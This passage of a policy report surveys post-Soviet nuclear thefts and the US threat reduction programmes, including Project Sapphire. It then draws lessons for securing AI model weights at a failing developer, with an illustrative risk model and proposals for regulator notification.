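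The claim that thefts became more common after 1991 is the hardest to prove. The Soviet Union did not carry out full inventories, so an employee could have stolen uranium in 1980 without anyone noticing, and the press could not have reported it. Smirnov said that before the economic reforms, none of his colleagues would have thought of stealing from the plant. That is believable, but it is one man's memory of one plant. The rise in known cases probably reflects a real increase, because so many of the old controls failed at once, but nobody can say how large the increase was.

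### Al Qa'qaa, 2003

The losses at Al Qa'qaa, a large explosives complex south of Baghdad, were different because the site had a good inventory. The IAEA had been monitoring explosives there since the 1990s. It was most concerned about HMX, which can set off a nuclear weapon, and kept the HMX in sealed bunkers. Inspectors counted the stock in January 2003 and checked the seals again in March, shortly before the US-led invasion.

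In October 2004, Iraq's interim government told the IAEA that about 342 tonnes of high explosives had disappeared, enough to load about 35 ten-tonne trucks. The missing material was 195 tonnes of HMX, 141 tonnes of RDX and 6 tonnes of PETN. The government blamed looting after 9 April 2003, the day Baghdad fell. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, passed the report to the UN Security Council.

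The timing of the disappearance became an issue in the US presidential election that autumn. US troops had reached the site in early April 2003 but had not stayed to guard it. The Bush administration suggested that Saddam Hussein's government might have moved the explosives before the troops arrived. However, a television crew travelling with American soldiers had filmed drums of explosives there on 18 April, in a bunker with what appeared to be an IAEA seal on the door, so at least some of the material was probably still there after Baghdad fell. An American officer said his unit had taken away about 250 tons of munitions from the site, but it was unclear whether this included any of the missing explosives.

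Good records made it possible to establish what was missing, to the nearest tonne, but they did not prevent the loss. A seal only shows an inspector that someone has opened a door, and from the middle of March no inspectors were there to check the seals.

### Goiânia, 1987

The accident in Goiânia, a city in central Brazil, is the best-documented case of a dangerous object left behind when an organisation moved out, though it did not involve a weapons programme. The details come from the IAEA's official 1988 report.

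A private radiotherapy clinic moved to new premises at the end of 1985. It took one treatment machine and left behind another, which contained a capsule of radioactive caesium-137. Under its licence, the clinic should have told the national nuclear authority, but it didn't. Others then partly demolished the building, and the machine stood unguarded in the ruins. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so the source lost only about 4 percent of its strength in the 21 months before anyone took it.

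On 13 September 1987, two men removed the part with the capsule, hoping to sell the metal as scrap. They did not know what was inside. They broke the capsule open while trying to dismantle the part, and a few days later they sold the pieces to a junkyard. The owner noticed that the powder glowed blue in the dark. He showed it to friends and relatives and gave some of it away.

The authorities did not find out for two weeks, even though several people had become ill. The junkyard owner's wife suspected the powder, and she and an employee took what remained of the source to a health office by bus. Doctors and technicians examined about 112,000 people and found contamination on 249. Four people died, including the owner's wife and his six-year-old niece. The source weighed less than 100 grams, but the clean-up produced about 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste.

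The thieves in Goiânia had no special access and no knowledge of or interest in radiation. They took the capsule because its container was worth something and nobody was there to stop them. Zaitseva and Hand list deaths or injuries from similar thefts in Turkey, Estonia, Thailand and elsewhere. They suggest that outsiders often commit such thefts because hospitals and factories with radiation sources are more numerous and less well guarded than nuclear plants.

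### Conditions that came before the thefts

The evidence is strongest for access by insiders. Zaitseva and Hand looked at seven known thefts or attempted thefts of weapons-usable material from identified sites, and insiders were responsible for all but the one at Sukhumi. These insiders were all fairly junior, such as technicians, sailors and low-ranking officers, but senior people may just be harder to catch. The director of an isotope factory at Mayak used false customs papers to export radioactive iridium to Britain for at least two years. Ewell reports that he was found out because one shipment went through St Petersburg, where the inspectors were more experienced than at his usual customs post. Iridium cannot be used in a bomb, but he could have used the same papers to export material that can.

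Weak accounting is a well-supported explanation for why thefts went unnoticed. Workers at a uranium plant in Glazov used almost the same method as Smirnov in the same year. They set aside a little of the permitted loss each month, and about 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium were gone before anyone checked. By contrast, a routine inventory at the Ignalina power station in Lithuania revealed that thieves had taken an entire seven-metre fuel assembly by tying it under a staff bus. Weak accounting is less clearly a cause of theft. It helps a thief who knows about it, as Smirnov did, but the men at Andreyeva Guba used a metal bar and did not need to exploit weak accounting.

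The evidence that poverty drove the thefts is mixed. Several thieves said they stole because they were poor, including a metalworker with three children who took 115 kilograms of uranium pellets from a fuel plant in 1993 after months without wages. But thieves have a reason to say this to a judge, and Smirnov's light sentence suggests that it could work. A bigger problem with this explanation is that there were no confirmed cases between the middle of 1995 and 1998, apart perhaps from Sukhumi, even though many nuclear workers were still waiting for their pay. In the autumn of 1996 the head of a weapons laboratory shot himself, apparently in despair because his staff had gone six months without wages. Poverty probably made theft more likely, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Better security at some sites, paid for by the first threat reduction programmes, may have helped prevent thefts,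 as may the arrests of earlier thieves.

Thieves also had to believe that somebody would buy what they stole. Smirnov got the idea from a newspaper, and Zaitseva and Hand say the same of many others. Hardly any of them had a real customer, so the rumour of a market seems to have been enough. The evidence for this is mostly what thieves said afterwards, but the rumour would explain why people stole a product they did not know how to sell.

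The losses at Sukhumi, Al Qa'qaa and Goiânia all followed a period when nobody was clearly in charge. Georgia, Abkhazia and Russia each had some connection with the Sukhumi institute, but none of them controlled both the building and its records. At Al Qa'qaa, the government had fallen and the army that defeated it had moved on. The clinic in Goiânia had moved out, and whoever was demolishing the building may not have known what the machine was. Three cases are a small sample, and they are well known because something went wrong. Nobody has counted the abandoned sites where nothing happened. The uranium in Kazakhstan, enough for more than two dozen bombs, sat for years after its programme ended with no known theft.

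## How did threat reduction programmes secure the stockpiles?

The United States helped remove uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994 as part of a much larger effort to secure what the Soviet Union had left behind. The main programme, Cooperative Threat Reduction, paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. It is often called Nunn-Lugar, after the two senators who proposed it.

### How the law came about

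Senator Sam Nunn visited Moscow in September 1991, ten days after a failed coup. The plotters had confined the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and taken away his equipment for authorising a nuclear launch. Nunn came home convinced that the Soviet empire was finished and that both countries had an enormous security problem, according to *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey, 2017).

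In 1991, Congressman Les Aspin proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid, and Senator Sam Nunn persuaded him to add help with dismantling nuclear weapons. Opposition to aiding the Soviet Union was strong, and Nunn withdrew the bill in mid-November. He then recruited the Republican senator Richard Lugar. On 21 November, Nunn invited 16 senators from both parties to breakfast, where Ashton Carter of Harvard briefed them on what might happen to the Soviet arsenal if the country broke up. Six days later, the Senate passed a new version of the bill by 86 votes to 8. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December, 13 days before Gorbachev resigned.

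The law let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help destroy Soviet weapons, move and store them safely, and prevent their spread. Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister, had asked Congress for the same amount in October. He soon became head of Minatom, the Russian ministry that ran most of the nuclear complex. Minatom kept the programme's experts away from its weapons-usable material until January 1995.

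Congress attached terms that slowed the spending. It allowed the Pentagon to spend $400 million but provided no new money, so officials had to find the funds in other military budgets. The president also had to certify that each recipient country met six conditions, such as respecting human rights and not replacing the weapons it destroyed.

### Slow money and early thefts

The first purchases were meant to protect warheads in transit. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed the legal agreement for the programme in June 1992, and 200 sets of armoured blankets for warheads reached Moscow in July. They came too late for the short-range warheads in the other republics, which Russia had already brought home. The Pentagon also offered surplus American railcars, but these were hard to adapt to Russian railways, so engineers spent two years developing kits to improve Russian railcars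 instead.

By June 1994, two and a half years after the law passed, the Pentagon had authority to spend more than $1 billion but had signed commitments for $223 million and paid out about $50 million, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994). It had lost the right to use another $212 million because officials did not transfer the money from other budgets within the two years allowed. Recipients caused some of the delay. Ukraine took nearly a year to sign an agreement on dismantling missiles, which held up $135 million.

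Money for guarding uranium and plutonium was spent even more slowly. GAO found that by the end of fiscal year 1995 the Pentagon had committed $59 million to this work in four countries but had spent only about $4 million. Until Minatom opened its sites, the work in Russia was limited to a production line for low-enriched fuel, which cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

| Date | Progress of the programmes | Thefts |
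|---|---|---|
| July 1992 | First armoured blankets reach Moscow | Leonid Smirnov is taking uranium home from the Luch plant in Podolsk |
| September 1993 | Minatom signs a $10 million agreement on material controls | Police have caught Smirnov; thieves have taken fuel rods from Andreyeva Guba |
| June 1994 | Three Russian institutes sign pilot agreements with American laboratories | The uranium stolen from Sevmorput turns up after seven months |
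| January 1995 | Minatom agrees to open five sites, later including Luch | Nine of the ten serious cases of 1992–1995 have come to light |
| February 1995 | The first two sites demonstrate finished upgrades | The tenth case follows in June |

The programme did almost nothing to prevent the early thefts because Congress had designed it mainly for weapons. Moltz (2000) notes in *Assessing US Nonproliferation Assistance to the NIS* that before 1995 it dealt almost exclusively with dismantling weapons. But the thieves took loose material, which was less well guarded than warheads. GAO knew of no thefts of Russian warheads. Starting with warheads was still defensible, since losing one would have been far worse than losing a jar of uranium powder.

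A second programme gained access to the material sooner. In December 1991, the directors of the American nuclear laboratories decided to approach their Russian counterparts directly, and the two sides began exchanging visits two months later. The Energy Department turned these contacts into a security programme in April 1994. That June, two Russian weapons laboratories and the Kurchatov Institute signed agreements, although Minatom was still refusing to let the Pentagon's experts see weapons-usable material.

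This "lab-to-lab" programme had spent $14 million of its $17 million by the end of the 1995 budget year. Personal trust probably helped, but the programme also had easier rules than the Pentagon, which had to buy American goods wherever feasible and keep formal rights to audit their use. The laboratories could buy from other suppliers, and they paid the Russian institutes on delivery of finished work.

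### What each measure could stop

Dismantling missiles, submarines and bombers reduced the danger of war and helped Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan give up nuclear weapons, but it did little to prevent theft. Taking warheads apart made theft easier in one respect, because it added to the uranium and plutonium stored outside weapons.

A separate deal disposed of much of the highly enriched uranium. In October 1991, the physicist Thomas Neff proposed in the New York Times that the United States should buy it. Under a contract signed in 1994, Russia mixed 500 tonnes of it with less enriched uranium, producing more than 14,000 tonnes of reactor fuel, which American power stations burned. The 500 tonnes was about two-fifths of all the highly enriched uranium the Soviet Union had made, and enough for 20,000 bombs at 25 kilograms each. A thief who stole the diluted fuel would need an enrichment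 plant to make it usable in a weapon. The process was slow, with shipments running from June 1995 to December 2013.

Moving material to fewer sites leaves fewer places to guard and fewer places where inventory errors can occur. It also takes material out of countries that cannot or do not want to protect it. All the warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had gone to Russia by the end of 1996. Later shipments removed about 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Georgia in 1998 and 234 kilograms from Ukraine between 2010 and 2012. Inside Russia, the United States helped build a storage facility at Mayak for 25,000 containers. Construction began in 1994, but the facility received no material until 2006. American agencies had been unable to confirm Russia's claim that it was short of storage space, and some thought Russia had enough.

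Consolidation creates a risk because warheads and material have to travel outside their fenced sites. Guarded transport uses armoured blankets, stronger containers, and railcars for cargo and guards to reduce this risk. American analysts told GAO that the equipment would help somewhat but not make Russian transport safe by Western standards. The Russians had turned down fire-suppression equipment for the railcars because it was too heavy.

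Fences, cameras and motion sensors mainly stop outsiders, by slowing them down and alerting the guards in time. Radiation detectors at the exits matter more against an employee, and Luch had none when Smirnov carried out his vials. From 1998, the Energy Department also put detectors at Russia's borders, and 383 crossing points had them by 2011. These give a second chance to catch a thief, but highly enriched uranium gives off little radiation, and lead shielding like the kind Smirnov used can hide much of that.

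Material accounting is meant to reveal a theft that the guards and detectors missed. Suppose a laboratory starts the month with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20, ships 30 and measures 1 kilogram of waste. It should have 89 kilograms left. If it weighs the stock and finds 88.6, it has to explain the missing 400 grams. At Luch, gaps of this size had gone unnoticed because they fell within the allowance for processing losses. The American programmes supplied computers, measuring instruments and training so that sites could measure what they had instead of relying on estimates.

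Records at one site are not enough if material moves between sites. GAO found in 1994 that Russia had never had a national system for comparing sites' records with shipments between them. The United States and Russia began work on one in 1995. But even a perfect system could not reveal earlier thefts, because its first count would include only the material still there.

Threat reduction programmes paid weapons scientists to stop them selling their knowledge abroad. When Secretary of State James Baker visited the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk in February 1992, its managers told him that the average salary was $15 a month. Officials worried less about the pay of guards and technicians, although Stern (1996) listed reliable salaries, along with background checks and training, as desirable parts of a nuclear security system. The scientist programmes were not designed to reach the junior staff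 who committed most of the known thefts. A scheme to house retired military officers might have reached a few potential thieves, but it lost support because Congress considered such projects too "soft".

### Project Sapphire

Officials in Kazakhstan found the uranium in 1992 at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, while working out what the Soviet government had left in the country. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* reports that even the local authorities had not known about the plant's secret work. Ulba had used the material to make fuel for a class of Soviet submarines. By 1993, the plant was almost bankrupt and had not paid its staff for months.

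*Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022) describes how the government offered the uranium to the United States through an informal channel. In September 1993, the plant's director, Vitalii Mette, met an American diplomat, Andy Weber, in the office of a hunting equipment seller. Mette told him about the uranium but did not say how much there was or how enriched. In December, he sent Weber a note with the answer, "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos".

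The US government asked its embassy for more information and then did nothing for a month. Kassenova suggests that officials were busy with Ukraine and North Korea, or that they had no procedure for removing another country's bomb material. In February 1994, Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, agreed to let an American expert examine the uranium. Some US officials wanted Russia to take it back, which would have avoided legal and financial trouble, but Russia was not interested. Kassenova thinks the Russian officials who knew about the uranium may have moved to other jobs.

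Planning the operation created a risk of leaks. American law required a public environmental assessment before the uranium could enter the country, so more people had to know about the operation. Jeff Starr, a Pentagon official on the project, feared that a leak would prompt outsiders to reach the uranium first or an Ulba worker to steal some and try to sell it. According to the Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*, he thought the number of people who knew had become "uncomfortably large" by the end of the summer.

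Three C-5s, the US Air Force's largest cargo planes, brought a team of 31 and its equipment in October. The declassified *Project Sapphire After Action Report* records that the uranium was in 1,032 containers of various shapes and sizes, as metal chunks, pellets, fuel rods, contaminated graphite and factory residue. Including the other materials mixed with it, it weighed about 2,200 kilograms. The team worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, for four weeks to repack it into 448 standard shipping containers, and finished on 11 November.

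The packers were good at their jobs but careless with secrets. Some phoned home on the local telephone system, and some discussed classified details in the hotel where foreigners could hear them. The military's report blames poor preparation and weak leadership. It came from a different agency, which may have been inclined to criticise the civilians, but it also praises their technical skill.

The planes then ran late. Only three of the five planned C-5s reached the staging base in Turkey, and nobody could explain what had happened to the other two. Bad weather, outdated forecasts and mechanical faults caused further delays. For nine days, the uranium sat at the plant, packed in sturdy containers that anyone could have moved. A convoy with Kazakh guards then took it to the airport at three in the morning, its trucks sliding on black ice. One plane left with half of the uranium on 20 November,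 and the rest followed the next day. The planes flew nonstop to the US state of Delaware, refuelling three times in the air, on the longest flights a C-5 had ever made.

Kazakhstan received about $20 million, plus medical supplies, computers, vehicles and security equipment for the plant. The cash comes to roughly $830,000 per bomb's worth of uranium. NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives the amount of uranium as 581 kilograms, rather than the usual 600.

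Project Sapphire is the clearest success of the threat reduction programmes. Flying the uranium out meant that nobody could steal it from Ulba, whereas copying a file to a safer place leaves the original behind. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The owner wanted to sell, the material was all in one plant, and Russia did not object. The operation still took 14 months from the first meeting to the last flight, and a dishonest plant director could have looked for another buyer.

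### What the scorecard counts

The programme published its results as a scorecard. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) reproduces the final version, from 31 May 2013. Some of its entries are:

| Item | Total by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Long-range land-based missiles destroyed | 926 | 1,288 |
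| Missile submarines destroyed | 33 | 40 |
| Train shipments of warheads | 616 | 829 |
| Warhead storage sites upgraded | 24 | 24 |

These counts of completed work do not show how many thefts the work prevented. In their foreword to the Pentagon's official history, Harahan's *With Courage and Persistence* (2014), Nunn and Lugar write that it is impossible to know what tragedies the programme averted.

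Some of the work would have happened anyway. GAO concluded in 1994 that Russia could meet its treaty obligations to eliminate missiles and launchers without American help, and that Pentagon officials had overstated the need for it. Russia also refused any help with dismantling warheads, so the first row does not mean that Americans dismantled 7,616 of them. Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian general, rejects the charge that the programme disarmed Russia. He argues in *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program* that it eliminated only missiles near the end of their working lives. The case that American help was needed is stronger for Ukraine, which lacked the equipment to dismantle its missiles. The United States planned to cover more than 70 percent of the cost.

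Site upgrades protect more directly against theft, but for years they did not reach the most important places. By early 2000, the Energy Department had identified 332 buildings that needed better security, and GAO found that it had not started work on 147 of them. Most of the buildings where work had not started or had stopped were in the nuclear weapons complex, where Russia limited access. Work sped up after 2005, when Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed to finish the physical upgrades by the end of 2008. Upgrades were complete at all 50 Russian navy sites by October 2006 and at Mayak in November 2008.

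The upgrades cost far more than planned. In 1996, the Energy Department expected to spend $400 million over seven years, though GAO warned that the total could exceed $1 billion. By 2012, according to Budjeryn and colleagues, the United States had spent about $4 billion on protecting and accounting for nuclear material in the former Soviet Union, and the work had grown to cover more sites.

It is hard to tell how much these upgrades improved security. Confirmed thefts of weapons-usable material became rare after the middle of 1995, when only a few sites had finished upgrades and many of the largest had none, so the upgrades cannot explain most of the early drop. They may have prevented more thefts in later years, but police were still seizing weapons-grade material in 2003, 2006, 2010 and 2011. Some of that material may have been stolen in the early 1990s, before any detectors were in place,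 so the seizures are weak evidence about whether the equipment worked.

The best evidence that the upgrades improved security is probably their mechanism. Detectors at the exits and accounts based on measurements would have made Smirnov's method much harder, whether or not anyone was planning to try it again.

The equipment also needs upkeep. A list of completed upgrades can include detectors that nobody calibrates and cameras that nobody watches. In February 2007, GAO reported progress at Russian sites but was uncertain whether the improvements would last.

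### Did paying the scientists work?

The largest programme for scientists was the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which gave research grants to former weapons experts. The United States, Russia, Japan and the European Union agreed to create it in 1992, but the Russian parliament delayed its start until 1994. By 2011, it had paid out more than $1 billion for projects involving over 30,000 scientists, or about $33,000 each. Though modest over 17 years, this was a large sum for people who had recently earned $180 a year.

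The grants paid for projects but did not keep whole institutes solvent. Vladimir Nechai, the laboratory director who shot himself in 1996, ran the laboratory that Baker had visited. He had toured the American weapons laboratories in 1992, when the exchanges began. By the time of his death, according to PONARS Eurasia, his employees were "close to starvation".

The best test of whether grants changed scientists' intentions is Ball and Gerber's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a survey of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Overall, 21 percent said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The figure was 12 percent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 percent among those who had not. With about 300 people in each group, the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

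The survey does not prove that the grants caused the difference. Successful applicants may have been better scientists with more contacts in the West, and so already less tempted by Iran. People who say they would consider a move rarely make one, and scientists on Western grants had a reason not to admit that they would consider it. Minatom also refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey left out the nuclear weapons laboratories that had caused the most concern. The science centre programme paid for this study of its own effects. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, judged the assistance a success overall but thought that policymakers still had to deal with the remaining fifth.

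Case studies from 2008, based on archives and extensive interviews, were less favourable. They concluded that the three main American-backed efforts to keep weapons knowledge from spreading had largely failed. The programmes were supposed to provide short-term income and then permanent civilian jobs, but few of the many experts they worked with found new careers. Over time, managers started to count how many people took part instead of how many left weapons work, and paid less attention to whether participants had weapons skills at all.

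GAO had just reached a similar conclusion about one of the three, the Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which tried to match weapons institutes with American companies. The department claimed to have engaged more than 16,770 scientists. According to FEDweek, this figure included people with no weapons experience, and the department had overstated the number of long-term jobs. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes told GAO that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Bellona (2008) reported that Congressman John Dingell asked whether the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists.

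Defenders of the programmes emphasise the short-term aim. The danger was greatest in the 1990s, when salaries had collapsed, so they count a grant that kept a weapons designer at home in 1995 as a success even if he never found civilian work. Ball took this view of the survey results and wanted the funding to continue. William Tobey, who ran the Energy Department's nonproliferation office from 2006 to 2009, still lists redirecting weapons scientists among the achievements of threat reduction. He was defending his former office, but the argument is reasonable.

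Both sides can be right, because the grants probably made some scientists less willing to leave during the worst years but mostly failed to create new careers. By 2007, however, Russia could afford to pay its own weapons scientists, so the short-term argument was much weaker and supporting younger recruits was hard to justify as an emergency measure.

### Access, secrecy and cost

American officials had to show Congress that Russia was using the aid as intended, so they needed to visit the sites that received it. The Russian security services saw these visits as an opportunity for American spying. Dvorkin recalls that some senior officials called the Americans' access to secrets at military sites unacceptable and even humiliating, though he thinks most Russians were satisfied with the programme. The Energy Department looked for indirect ways to check how the aid was used, but it could not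 improve buildings its experts were not allowed to see.

Congress had its own complaints, some of which conflicted. Moltz lists critics who thought too much of the money went to Russia and too little to American contractors, and others who thought too much went on trips by American laboratory staff and too little on the Russian sites. Some also worried that American aid for scrapping old missiles helped Russia rearm by freeing its own money for new ones. In 2002, George W. Bush could not certify that Russia was complying with existing agreements, and new Pentagon projects there stopped for a time. Congress abolished the certification requirement in 2007.

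Some money was lost to taxes, bureaucracy and fraud. Officials in poor regions saw the programme as a source of hard currency and tried to tax it until the Russian parliament exempted it in 1999. In 2005, Swiss authorities arrested Yevgeny Adamov, a former head of Minatom, on American charges of diverting $9 million from a nuclear security project. A Russian court later convicted him of fraud but suspended his sentence.

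Dvorkin blames much of the waste on the way Russia organised the work. In Ukraine, one deputy defence minister controlled customs, site access, contractors and finances, and the process ran with almost no problems. In Russia, several ministries shared responsibility for the same projects, each with its own rules and permits. A proposal to put one body in charge of each project failed because no ministry wanted to give up its share of the money.

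### How cooperation with Russia ended

Russia began to withdraw while relations were still fairly good. In July 2011, it announced it would leave the science centre agreement. In October 2012, it declined to renew the legal agreement behind Cooperative Threat Reduction, which was due to expire in June 2013. Russia could now pay for more of the work itself, and it wanted to be an equal partner with the United States in helping other countries secure their material.

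The two governments agreed on a replacement in June 2013, just before the old agreement expired. Most of the nuclear security work continued. Joint dismantling of missiles, bombers and chemical weapons stopped, and Russia took over the cost.

The 2013 replacement arrangement lasted 18 months. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the United States suspended several joint working groups, but existing projects continued with Rosatom, the state corporation that succeeded Minatom. That autumn, Russia said it would approve no new nuclear security projects for 2015 and would not attend the next international summit on the subject. On 16 December 2014, it ended the arrangement and stopped cooperating at most of its weapons complexes and civilian nuclear sites.

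Russia and the United States still worked together to remove highly enriched uranium from some other countries. Inside Russia, the fences, detectors and accounting systems remained, but Russia alone now had to maintain them, and American experts could no longer visit to check whether it did.

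## Which of those measures would protect model weights?

American and Russian engineers designed the fences, detectors and accounting systems of the 1990s to protect a metal, which can be in only one place at a time. Model weights are files that can be copied, so some of these measures work well for them, some need changes, and a few hardly work at all.

### How weights differ from uranium

Better accounting could have exposed Leonid Smirnov's thefts of uranium from the Luch plant, because the uranium he took was missing. Copying a model's weights removes nothing, so the developer has to detect the copying as it happens or find a trace of it in a log.

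Smirnov's 1.5 kilograms was about 6 percent of the amount needed for a bomb, but someone who copies one full set of weight files has the whole model. If a developer destroys 11 of its 12 copies, there are fewer places to steal from, but a thief who gets the twelfth can do as much harm as before.

Developers also start with many copies, since training produces them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that even tamper-proof logs might miss a copy, because somebody could extract the weights through a side channel, a physical trace such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider. The technical difficulty is real, although Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the point supports his case for not training dangerous models in the first place.

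Copying the files may take only hours, and the loss is permanent. The authorities recovered the Sevmorput uranium after seven months, but a developer that discovered a leak that late could not get the weights back.

A thief also needs computing power to use stolen weights, but by Barnett's figures a few AI chips can run a frontier model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train. This is a smaller obstacle than building a bomb from stolen uranium.

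Model weights are easier to protect than uranium in two ways. Most models fall behind free ones within months, so a developer may need only a year or two of strong protection, while a country that keeps U-235 has to guard it indefinitely because its half-life is about 700 million years. Unlike uranium, weights can also be encrypted, so the owner only has to guard a short key.

### What carries over

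The comparison below is an inference from these differences, since nobody has tried a threat reduction programme for weights.

| Nuclear measure | Nearest equivalent for weights | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Material accounting | A registry of copies and keys | Partly: it finds forgotten copies, not thefts |
| Moving material to fewer sites | Deleting all but a few copies | Yes, if the developer finds the others |
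| Fences, cameras and exit detectors | Offline storage | Yes against outsiders, less well against staff |
| Grants for weapons scientists | Retention pay for staff with access | Yes, but for a different reason |
| Diluting uranium into reactor fuel | Deleting the weights | Only if no copy survives |
| Radiation detectors at borders | Checks on data leaving the country | Hardly: an encrypted file looks like any other encrypted data |

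A registry helps a developer with tasks such as deleting spare copies or handing a buyer a complete list, but it can't do the main job of material accounting, which is to compare what is in the store with what should be there. RAND warns that a company's network may contain several untracked copies, because researchers copy weights to other servers to work on them. From SL2 up, it recommends that the company either block such copies or search for them regularly. It also recommends recording every sensitive interaction in a log that staff can add to but not edit, which, unlike the registry, might reveal a theft.

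The EU Code already requires signatories to keep a registry of storage locations. For a company that might fail, the registry should also list the keys, and someone outside the company should hold a duplicate of the registry. But people can copy a key as easily as any other file, so the list can't show whether somebody has taken one.

Of those measures, reducing the number of copies applies best to model weights. It is also much easier than removing uranium, which took 14 months and three cargo planes in Project Sapphire. A developer that has encrypted its weights properly can erase a spare copy in a fraction of a second, and can send the remaining copies anywhere without a convoy if the key travels separately. It should probably keep two copies in case a fire destroys one.

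Offline storage serves the same purpose as a fence, because a hacker who can't reach the files over a network has to send or recruit a person. Stopping that person on the way out is harder than it was at Luch because a portable drive, unlike uranium, gives off no radiation, so guards have to look for the drive itself. RAND would ban all devices near the storage at SL4. At SL5, it would set rules strict enough to stop even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

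The science grants did not reach the junior staff who committed most of the known thefts, so retention pay should go to the engineers who run the storage and hold the keys. That group could be small. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, says that most work at AI developers would not require direct read access to a full frontier model's weights.

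The reason for paying engineers is also different, because the main danger is an engineer leaving without a replacement rather than poverty. The company should therefore pay a retention bonus only after the engineer has handed over the keys and records. US bankruptcy law sharply restricts these bonuses for top managers but is more lenient towards ordinary employees.

Retention pay does little for know-how. Far more people have it, and they would still have it when they left.

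### A failing developer with 60 days of cash

An invented developer shows how the measures combine. All the figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The developer has 12 stored copies of its best model, but its records list only nine. Forty people have access. It has enough cash for 60 days, and a buyer will take over on day 120. While the developer can pay its security staff, each copy has a 0.05 percent chance per month of being stolen by outsiders, and each person with access has a 0.02 percent chance per month of taking the weights. After day 60, nobody reads the logs, and both chances are five times as high.

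The chance of theft is then about 2.8 percent in the first 60 days and 14 percent in the next 60. Adding these gives 16.8 percent, which slightly overstates the total chance. The table shows what happens if the developer adds the measures one after another, all on the first day.

| Measure added | What changes | Chance of theft by day 120 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 copies, 40 people, security staff until day 60 | 16.8% |
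| Registry | A search finds the three unlisted copies | 16.8% |
| Fewer copies | The developer deletes ten, leaving two | 10.8% |
| Fewer people | 32 people lose access, leaving eight | 3.1% |
| Offline storage | The risk from outsiders falls by four-fifths | 2.2% |
| Retention pay and a guarded site | Protection continues until day 120 | 0.7% |

The registry changes nothing by itself, but the next step depends on it. Without the search, the developer would delete seven of the nine listed copies and believe it had two left when it had five. The chance of theft would then be 12.6 percent instead of 10.8 percent.

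Paying the security staff for another 60 days is the most effective single measure, cutting the chance from 16.8 to 5.6 percent, because most of the risk comes after they leave. This assumes that the risk rises fivefold when they leave. If it only doubled, the chance would start at 8.4 percent, and removing 32 people's access would reduce it to 4.6 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for the extra pay. A developer that doesn't know which assumption is right should start with the registry, deletions and access cuts, because they cost very little.

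Almost nine-tenths of the final 0.7 percent comes from the eight people who still have access. Requiring two of them to approve each use would reduce this further. According to AI Frontiers, the US National Security Agency introduced a similar rule for sensitive data and high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden's leaks. None of these measures helps if somebody took a copy before the first day.

Suppose the extra 60 days cost $1.2 million: $1 million for ten people at $50,000 a month each, including bonuses, and $200,000 for the site. If the cheaper measures are already in place, this spending reduces the chance of theft by about 1.4 percentage points. If the model would sell for $30 million and a theft would make it worthless, the creditors gain about $430,000 on average, so they should refuse to pay. But if a theft would also do $500 million of damage to other people, the public would gain about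 $7 million on average from the spending.

### Telling a regulator in time

The owner of a US nuclear reactor must notify its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regional office in writing immediately after a bankruptcy case begins, giving the court and the filing date, according to NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 50*. When NRC proposed the requirement, it reported that some licensees had filed for bankruptcy without its knowledge. NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Bankruptcy Filing; Notification Requirements* explains the concern that a company in severe economic hardship might be unable to operate safely.

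NRC says it set a short deadline because waiting 30 days or more might prevent it from acting before a hazard develops or gets worse. The company only has to forward a copy of the bankruptcy petition, and an AI developer could do the same at almost no cost.

But notice at filing may come too late to protect the weights. If the hypothetical developer files when its cash runs out on day 60, the regulator finds out as the security staff leave. The regulator would need a warning while the company still has money, for example when its cash will last less than 120 days.

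Nuclear rules contain something closer to this. Under a newer rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Licensee's change of status; financial qualifications*, a licensee that will stop being an electric utility must normally give the commission new financial information, covering its next five years of operation, at least 75 days beforehand. An electric utility can recover its costs through regulated prices, so losing that status makes its income less certain. Reactor owners that decide to stop operating for good also have 30 days to certify that decision in writing, under regulations published by GPO (2012), the US government's printer.

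Notice is useful only if the recipient can act on it. The nuclear regulator has inspectors and can suspend a licence, but nobody licenses AI developers in the same way. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven US security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to outline a regulator with such powers. It would be a new institute within the Commerce Department that registers high-risk models, approves security plans, inspects sites and receives quarterly risk reports. Quarterly reporting would also need a financial trigger, since a company with 60 days of cash could fail between reports.

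### Plans and money made ready in advance

Since 2010, US law has required the largest banks to file plans, often called living wills, explaining how they could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. If regulators find a plan inadequate, they can make the bank hold more capital or limit its growth.

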